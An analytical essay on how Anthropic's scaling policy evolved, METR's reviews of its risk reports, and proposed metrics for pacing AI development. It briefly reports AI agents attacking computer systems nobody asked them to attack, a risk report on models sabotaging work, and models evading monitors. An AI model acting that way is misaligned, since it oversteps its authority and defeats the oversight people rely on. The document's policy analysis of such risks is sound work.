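Holden Karnofsky led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety framework and published a long account of how the earlier versions had worked inside the company. He had helped devise this kind of policy in 2023 with METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says the earlier commitments led Anthropic to build defences it would not otherwise have built, but also put pressure on staff to conclude that its models were below the dangerous thresholds. He was defending the new version and had a reason to find fault with the old one, but much of his account is unflattering to Anthropic, and the company's own change logs and outside reviews support large parts of it.

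### Defences against misuse

The clearest success concerns *jailbreaks*, tricks that get a model to answer questions its developer has trained it to refuse. Once Anthropic's models reached the third safety level, the policy required the company to make them hard to jailbreak for help with chemical or biological weapons. Its researchers built filters called Constitutional Classifiers, and Karnofsky says they prioritized the work largely because of the policy.

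Engineers also had to fit the filters into the systems that serve customers without making those systems slow or expensive. Someone had to decide which customers to exempt, and other companies that sell access to the models had to run the same filters. Much of this work fell to people who had other priorities and disagreed about what was dangerous. In Karnofsky's view, a public goal backed by the leadership got them to cooperate. Anthropic also published a report on how it met the standard, and staff who wanted to relax a filter knew they would have to explain the change in the next update.

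Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. A critic who replied under the post doubted there was much of a result, and guessed that about ten hours' work is enough to jailbreak almost any model, which would barely delay somebody seriously trying to build a weapon. The critic admitted thinking about the question for only about five hours, but neither side offered a measurement of how long a capable attacker would need.

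Anthropic has since set a goal that is closer to a measurement. In February 2026 it publicly committed to finding jailbreaks by its own methods, by January 2027, at least as well as all the participants in its *bug bounty*, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal on 6 October 2026 with an automated system, which it compared with the bounties it had run between April and September. The design is good because outsiders who earn money by finding faults set the standard. However, Anthropic judged the comparison itself, and the goal covered only chemical and biological weapons.

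Security against theft went less well. Some staff thought level 3 required protection even against skilled employees with authorised access to the model, while others assumed a lower standard. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended the policy to exclude such "sophisticated insiders". Its reason, given in the change log of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), was that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a jailbreak, not from a stolen model. That may well be right, but Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month it put the level 3 protections into force.

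### Tests that could not do what the policy asked

The early policy also relied on the tests for more than they could deliver. Its first version called for a sixfold buffer, meaning a model had to be far enough below a dangerous level that a sixfold increase in scale would not bring it to that level. It named some of the tests in advance and required a full round every three months.

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and listed several shortfalls in its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests was three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it answer several times and keeping the best answer. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because the company's methods could not give confident predictions of that kind.

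The second version, in October 2024, removed most of these requirements. Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates, extended the interval to six months, and replaced the tests named in advance with a written case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and act without human help as a threshold that required stronger protections, and made it a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing. In March 2025, two months before it activated the level 3 protections, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below.

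Anthropic had a reasonable explanation for each change. A test chosen in 2023 may be useless for a model built two years later, and a team that must test every three months has little time to improve its methods. The reviewers also openly reported failures that outsiders could not have found. But almost every change gave the company more room for judgement, and outsiders can check a score against a published pass mark much more easily than they can check an argument. The commitment had exposed the weakness of the tests, and Anthropic responded mostly by reducing what it required of them.

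### The grey zone

If-then commitments assume that a company will notice when a model becomes dangerous. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single point at which this happens. He describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but cannot convince others that it is high.

Anthropic entered this zone in May 2025, when it activated its level 3 protections because it could not rule out that its newest model would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised controlled trial. The trial's results had not been published when Karnofsky wrote.

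Even a careful trial can fail to show whether a model helps. Suppose that 100 novices attempt a difficult laboratory procedure with a model's help and 100 attempt it without. Eight of the first group succeed and five of the second. The difference is three percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about four points worse to ten points better. The model may have made no difference, or it may have tripled the novices' chances. A much larger trial would narrow the range, but it would take longer, and the company would probably have released a better model by the time it ended.

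The grey zone undermines the idea that a pause would alert the world. METR's original 2023 proposal let a company continue if its rivals raced ahead, provided it told its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky thinks that a company that raised such an alarm without convincing evidence would seem to be crying wolf, and that its competitors would benefit.

One answer to uncertainty is to put the burden of proof on the company, as Kasirzadeh recommended. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when the protections were nearly ready and adopting them was manageable. At the next levels, the evidence would have been just as unclear, but caution would have been far more disruptive. The policy implied protection against hackers working for governments, which Karnofsky believed the company could not achieve in time without pausing development, possibly for years.

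### Pressure on the assessors

Karnofsky writes that if the people assessing a model had decided it had reached one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required Anthropic to slow down or stop unilaterally, with little benefit to the public. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to call the safeguards adequate, but says Anthropic had not made unreasonable calls. An employee could hardly say otherwise in public, but it is still unusual for one to admit the pressure.

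The old policy attached a very large penalty to a judgement that a few employees made from ambiguous evidence. The resulting pressure has the same source as the misreporting in English hospitals, where managers risked losing their jobs over figures their own staff recorded. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies that rewards should be weak when much of what matters is hard to measure.

By February 2026, the evidence had become ambiguous. In a log entry dated 10 February, Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold of being able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. But it wrote that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and needed judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, the new version of the policy no longer contained that threshold.

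The timing looks bad, but two facts favour the company. Karnofsky had been arguing for a rewrite since February 2025, long before this model existed. Anthropic also published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, which is close to what it would have had to do if it had declared the threshold crossed.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

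| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | An implied pause, with an escape clause if competitors were less careful | No general pause |
| Level 3 protections already in place | Required | Still required |
| Protection against theft by governments | Expected at higher levels, never fully defined | A recommendation to the industry |
| Assessment of risk | A case that a model was below a threshold, or that its safeguards were adequate | A *Risk Report* every three to six months, covering public models and some internal ones |
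| Plans for better safeguards | Tied to thresholds | A *Frontier Safety Roadmap* of public goals that are not "hard commitments" |

The sections on competitors keep part of the promise to pause. Anthropic says it will delay development if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else, or if all its close rivals have strong protections and it does not. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies, so the remaining promise depends on another thing that nobody can yet measure well.

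*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, is the most careful outside assessment. They began with a rather negative view and became more positive as they studied the details. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have attracted scrutiny that a frank report will not. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without adopting the new reports. But they had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer a company that is honest about its limits to one that leaves in place a promise it will not honour.

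The critics' most useful point is that Anthropic could have promised more without new science or a competitor's cooperation. For example, it could have set a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability level. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

The critic who commented on Karnofsky's post thought Anthropic had broken a promise. Anthropic employees had told the critic more than a dozen times that the policy was a firm commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. They had also insisted that Anthropic was on course to withstand government hackers, which the critic had thought plainly unachievable. Karnofsky replies that every version of the policy allowed for revision, but accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave. Karnofsky also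 admits doubting from the start that a company could protect a model from governments if AI advanced quickly, but supporting the goal anyway in the hope that somebody would "figure something out".

Karnofsky concludes from this experience that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable, and suggests that runners go faster when they try to beat their personal best than when they try to beat the world record. The history of car emissions supports the point to some extent, since the catalytic converter had already worked before Congress forced its adoption. That history also suggests a weakness in the new approach. Car makers did not choose their own limits, whereas a company that sets its own goals can select ones it is able to meet, and will then tend to meet them. Anthropic's early Roadmap goals included launching some research projects and writing an internal report, and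 it completed both within six weeks.

### One threshold, several wordings

The threshold that has mattered most since then concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic fears that if models do much of the work of building better models, every other danger could arrive faster than anyone can prepare for it. The company has reworded the threshold repeatedly:

| Version | What would cross the line |
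|---|---|
| March 2025 | At a lower level, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. At a higher level, one that could dramatically speed up the growth in AI's effective scale |
| February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| April 2026 | The same doubling, with a clearer statement that it refers to AI's overall capabilities and not to researchers' productivity |
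| July 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost; or progress, observed or expected, at double the earlier rate, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part |

The April clarification makes a large difference, although Anthropic described it as minor. The July version gives an example in which computing power grows threefold in a year and better algorithms multiply its effect by another three, for a total of nine. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for a total of 9 × 9, or 81. If computing power still triples, better algorithms must multiply its effect by 27. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithms have to improve three times as fast as before.

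Researchers must then speed up by even more, because they also need computing power for experiments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic model in which labour and this computing power matter equally. Progress on algorithms then rises only with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times as much, rising to perhaps ten once researchers have used up the easier ideas. Under the interpretation Anthropic rejected in April, AI would have crossed the threshold as soon as it doubled researchers' productivity.

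Other revisions also made the threshold harder to reach. In February the baseline was progress from 2018 to 2024. By July it was the fastest sustained progress the company had seen without significant help from AI, which cannot be slower than the average. Companies with climate pledges can gain a similar advantage by choosing a convenient base year. Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI only kept progress steady while other sources of progress slowed.

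However, two parts of the July wording make the threshold easier to reach. An expected doubling counts as well as an observed one, and AI's contribution has to be plausible, not proven. Because the revisions make the threshold harder to reach in some ways and easier in others, they look more like a struggle with a difficult definition than a steady loosening of the rules. Anthropic wrote in the July change log that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

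### Outside evaluators gain access

The strongest sign that the commitments improved the tests is that outsiders now examine some of Anthropic's evidence. In October 2025, METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, for which Anthropic shared unredacted drafts. The reviewers warned that their methods would not work against a developer who tried to game the review.

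In the next, harsher review, METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Part of Anthropic's case was a survey of how its staff used the models, but METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to show much about risk. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Few companies have let an outsider publish a judgement like this about their main safety document, and the old policy's thresholds would not have produced one.

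By then Anthropic had decided to require external review only in narrow circumstances. Karnofsky is cautious because unfair criticisms from a reviewer would be hard to answer without revealing secrets, and because suitable reviewers are scarce. Many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to them, so even a non-profit reviewer may not be fully independent.

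METR helped develop the idea of these policies and now reviews how a company applies them. Its staff come from the same small field as the people whose work they check, and its access depends on the company's goodwill. METR criticised Anthropic in May, which suggests that these ties do not prevent tough findings. But the ties could still affect which questions reviewers think to ask, which is harder to detect.

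### METR's assessment of November 2026

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main findings.

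METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this estimate partly on Anthropic's version of an index, published by the research group Epoch AI, that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's version had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

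| Approach | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's models, range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The threshold is a doubling, and these estimates fall on both sides of it. The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. The tests are also becoming too easy, and once models score near the maximum, further improvement barely raises their scores.

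The threshold also requires AI to be a plausible cause. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not responsible, but thought that other factors probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious concern, because publishing ways to speed up AI development would add to the danger the policy is meant to contain, but a company would also have commercial reasons to keep such information secret. METR had the right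 to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

Midway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a check on how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. During discussions with Anthropic, one member of the team received a job offer from the company and declined it. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR added that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

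The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the study but wished it had redacted less. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) backs a suggestion that Congress should subpoena the company for the full evidence. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) Mowshowitz also points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend, so outside testers with access only to released products would probably have missed the acceleration, however good their tests were.

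### Just below two

On the same day, METR published a separate review of what Anthropic had told the public in August. The company's Risk Report had said the acceleration had "not yet" reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

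The pace of AI research cannot be measured precisely, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

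This is weaker evidence of distortion than the spike of ambulance arrivals just under eight minutes, since it is one figure and the private report described the doubt. But the public version included only the reassuring part of an uncertain result, several months after Anthropic had removed the pause that Karnofsky blamed for the pressure on assessors. Removing the pause did not remove every reason to stay below the threshold, because competitors, regulators and customers also read these reports.

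### Met on expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and its prospectus had to describe the risks to investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the relevant passage. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

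The day before, Anthropic had published its safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model. It did not consider the model to have crossed the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's expected pace. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, had already concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

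A good argument for counting expectations is that a test score shows how fast research was going when staff built the model, which may have been months earlier. A company that waits for the scores will therefore act late. Most of the goals in the other cases made no provision for expectations. European officials replaced the weak carbon dioxide test years after drivers' records had shown the problem.

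But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a score. Anthropic did not name the future models, say how much acceleration it expected from them, or give dates. It had redacted forecasts for future models, among other material, from METR's report, so the public cannot see the kind of evidence the decision depended on. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

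The November announcement fits Karnofsky's prediction that assessors would find it easier to be honest once a finding no longer carried drastic consequences. Under the old policy, the same finding would have implied a pause unless Anthropic had security that could withstand attacks by governments. Under the new policy, the company only has to carry out plans it had largely published already, such as keeping and analysing records of all critical AI development. Legal liability is another possible explanation. Investors can sue a company over a misleading prospectus, but nobody can sue in quite the same way over a voluntary safety policy. The most explicit statement about this threshold so far appeared in a document that lawyers had reason to check line by line.

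The decision also leaves it unclear whether an outsider must review the next Risk Report. Version 3.4 requires external review when a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses this threshold. If Anthropic has crossed the threshold as a company but none of its models has, a literal reader could conclude that the rule does not yet apply. But the plan for the threshold does include Risk Reports with external review, and Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

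## What could a limit on the pace of AI development be measured by?

Under the safety frameworks, each AI company decides for itself when a model is dangerous. In 2026 many people inside those companies began to argue that this would not be enough if AI sped up AI research, because no company would want to slow down while its rivals carried on. They called for the whole industry to slow down, although no one had yet agreed how to measure its pace.

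### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of pacing automated AI research, but left open when those means should be used. They wrote that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace this research today. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and two Anthropic leaders, Dario Amodei and chief science officer Jared Kaplan.

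By September Amodei was no longer willing to wait, and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought that even an extra year or two, spent on safety research, could greatly reduce the risk.

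The plan had three steps. The first was to let outside evaluators work inside AI companies, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

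A limit on the pace of AI development needs a unit. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), an article from a German site about AI, pointed out that nobody had yet answered the obvious question of how to measure the pace. The question still mattered in November, when Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One was speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without restraint, and another was pacing the frontier. By then OpenAI had suggested a number that might serve as the measure.

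### What pretraining loss measures

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. In *reinforcement learning*, developers reward the model for solving problems, writing code and behaving as an assistant should. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts unseen text after the first stage.

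At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that point is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of one half gives 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. For a text of n tokens, the loss is the average:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

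Researchers also call this figure cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, and lower is better. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a coin toss.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, gives OpenAI's own figures for models going back to GPT-3.5, tested on text from the company's internal code. The table uses the values that KIberblick lists. The third column converts them into the typical probability that each model gave to the correct token, assuming the usual natural logarithms.

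| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability given to the correct token | What Pachocki says came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | below 0.8 | over 45% | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
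| Next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | Unknown, but probably transformative |

The probability rose by only ten percentage points between GPT-3.5 and the newer model, while the abilities changed enormously. The table matches probabilities to abilities after the fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Pachocki concedes that loss does not show what a model can do, and that nobody knows how low it can go.

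AI companies had long kept such figures to themselves. Pachocki wrote that publishing them "took some consideration" because they help competitors, but that shared safety measures were more urgent. OpenAI released them ten weeks after Amodei's September essay, and Anthropic published its own curve twelve days later. The companies already used this metric in research, but the call for a slower pace probably helped make it public.

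### Common limits

Pachocki prefers loss to ordinary tests because tests of particular skills soon become too easy. Loss has remained the same measure for years, and Lorica (2026) agrees in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks became obsolete.

Under the proposal, developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, and would then set the next limit. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's practice of reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which is becoming a less reliable check. The argument for urgency is based on mathematics, where solutions to long-standing problems began to appear one after another in a single company chat thread soon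 after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027.

A threshold of this kind would avoid the grey zone that troubled Anthropic, in which assessors could neither rule out a danger nor demonstrate one, because anyone with the model and the test text can calculate the loss. But the milestone for resuming has no metric. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the proposal, doubted that anyone knew how to get strong evidence that resuming was safe, or would find out soon. If he is right, companies would have an exact rule for when to stop but would have to argue about when to start again, with billions of dollars at stake.

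### The acceleration in OpenAI's figures

METR's staff fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's 13 published models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and a colleague, 2026). Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A developer would need about 2.7 years to get from 0.76 to 0.70 at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one. A limit that looked years away in 2025 could therefore start to bind within months.

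One reason for caution is that only 13 points determine two slopes and a turning point. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test text is small. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Ord has also objected that the test text is code, and that recent models have trained on more code than older ones, which would make the fall look steeper than the general improvement. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected the earlier figures.

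### Different companies, different tokens

The way a model splits text into tokens matters much more when people compare companies. David Manheim, who co-wrote the classification of Goodhart's law, raised the problem on the day of the proposal in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so their average loss per token is lower even if both companies' models predict the text equally well.

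Suppose two models read the same 40,000-character text and have the same total loss of 7,000. One splits the text into 10,000 tokens and the other into 13,000, and the agreed limit is a loss of 0.68 per token.

| | Fewer, longer tokens | More, shorter tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss on the text | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Number of tokens | 10,000 | 13,000 |
| Loss per token | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Past the limit of 0.68? | No | Yes |
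| Loss per character | 0.175 | 0.175 |

The models are equally good at predicting this text, but only the one with shorter tokens appears to have passed the limit. Dividing by characters instead of tokens removes the difference. Several OpenAI employees quickly replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. Manheim accepted that the wording allowed for the adjustment, but thought that people seeking a common rule in good faith should not leave their rivals to explain why the rule was unfair.

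Correcting the arithmetic would not make the companies' figures comparable, because each company tests on its own text. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights. Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, think an outside body could fairly easily make a shared test text (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). The choice of text may matter less than Ord fears. Ivanov tested models that anyone can download on different mixtures of code, web pages and other material, and the choice of mixture hardly affected the main result (*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, 2026).

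### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan thought loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most important problem with using loss is that it does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. Kaplan used Anthropic's combined score of general ability to show how much loss leaves out. The scores below appear in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), and in Lorica's article.

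| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion from OpenAI's graph, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same loss despite being nearly three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining, so a company could have obeyed a strict limit on loss and still produced most of the improvement.

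Kaplan also objects that a company could raise its reported loss with almost no effort by changing how it trains, without making the model any weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model built never to use the letter Z. Such a model gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, and the logarithm makes its loss infinite. An auditor would notice that, but a company could also change how it splits text into tokens or train on material that worsens the score less obviously.

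This kind of gaming is easier than what car makers did, which was to make cars look cleaner than they were. A company under a capability limit has to make its model look less capable than it is, and there are many ways to do badly on a test. Manheim thinks loss is still harder to distort than most alternatives, except through deliberate sabotage. That exception matters because a company has a strong reason to sabotage a measurement that could delay its next product.

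The remaining drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models unintended aims. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. This objection is serious because the limit could make models less safe even as the metric indicated that development had slowed. Kaplan has more evidence on this than most outsiders, though Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how any limit works.

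Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss:

- *Overall capability once training is complete.* This would register the gains from reinforcement learning, but the tests behind it wear out, which was Pachocki's reason for preferring loss.
- *The ability to evade monitoring.* It comes closest to the danger that worries both scientists. A model that was good at evading monitors might also evade this test.
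- *How much AI speeds up AI research.* Anthropic has already struggled to define a threshold for this.

Each of these measures is closer than loss to what people fear, but harder to assess. Kaplan also suggested combining them with Amodei's idea that a company should wait for a period after training a new model before using it to develop stronger AI. An evaluator could enforce a waiting period with little more than a calendar and a log of who used the model, because nobody has to decide how capable the model is. But a fixed waiting period slows cautious and reckless companies equally, regardless of whether anyone uses the time well.

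### How much would a limit on loss slow things down?

Ivanov tried to estimate this from 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's score on Epoch's index from its release date and the loss of the pretrained model it was built on. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The scores of the best downloadable models rose by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52% as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

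On that estimate, a perfectly enforced limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov stresses that the result may not carry over to the leading companies' models. The estimate also comes from a period when developers were free to improve pretraining, and if a limit prevented that, they would probably work harder on other ways to make progress. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for later training alone to produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers.

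They also worry that companies' researchers could keep finding better pretraining methods without using them while the limit was in force. If the limit ended or a company broke it, the unused methods could allow a very fast catch-up, and someone could steal them in the meantime. Still, the three would support the limit as it stands if a reasonable outside body applied it. They expect that people would notice the most blatant gaming and could tighten the standard in response. This is essentially Sabel and Zeitlin's argument for provisional goals and regular revision, and it depends on companies agreeing to each revision after they have adapted to the previous one.

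### Counting computing power

A different approach is to limit what goes into AI research instead of measuring the model that comes out. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies keep their chips but use fewer of them to make AI more capable. (This is the same Larsen, who prefers compute limits to loss limits.) The scheme works as follows:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with details such as who ran it, on what kind of chip and for how long.
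2. It converts the hours on different chips into one unit and sorts the jobs by whether they make AI more capable. Work that improves both safety and capability counts as capability work.
3. Every two weeks or so, it publishes the shares, its method and its estimated error rate, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the non-capability side.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

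In their example of a company that is not pacing itself, 66% of computing power goes towards capabilities, including 2% that serves customers whose conversations the company later uses for training. Under pacing, the capabilities share falls to 20% and serving customers takes 51%, so the company could earn money from the chips it had moved.

A share of computing power measures effort rather than progress. Under the simple economic model in which labour and computing power matter equally to AI research, cutting the share from 66% to 20%, a reduction of about 70%, would slow progress on algorithms by only about 45%. Growing help from AI researchers could cancel much of that slowdown. Kaplan's disclosure that companies can train leading models with less computing power than outsiders assumed also suggests that computing power is an imperfect measure of progress, and it matters for laws that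 set thresholds in training compute.

Dean and Larsen list at least seven loopholes and say their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They worry most that, without anyone lying, a company could benefit from research on computers outside its own log or classify capability research as something else. The random sample helps with misclassification. If a tenth of the computing power reported as harmless were mislabelled, a sample of 30 projects would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If only 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be about 45%. In either case, somebody would still have to recognise the project from its description.

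They think stronger auditing could keep the error within about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company reporting 20% could be using 26%, which is 30% more than it reported. They recommend putting the figures in documents where false statements have consequences, starting with the frameworks California requires and then moving to financial disclosures. The frankness of Anthropic's prospectus supports the idea.

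### How much of the research AI does

Five days after Amodei's September essay, Anthropic published three measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They are the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic included a snapshot of its own figures and planned to let the evaluators inside the company monitor them. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that the first measure separates work on which AI "collaborates" with people from work that it "leads", for instance by deciding the direction of the research. According to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic's model Claude led about a quarter of the work.

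The share of AI research led by AI is the measure closest to the fear behind the debate, that AI will build its successors without meaningful human control. But it doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be much larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if AI leads only minor tasks.

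The word "leads" also leaves room for gaming. Suppose AI leads 26 of a company's 100 tasks. If the company starts recording each of the 74 human-led tasks as two smaller ones, the AI's share falls to 15% without any change in who does the work. The company might also count a task as human-led when a manager only glances at the AI's plan and approves it. Without shared definitions, two companies with nearly identical laboratories could report very different figures.

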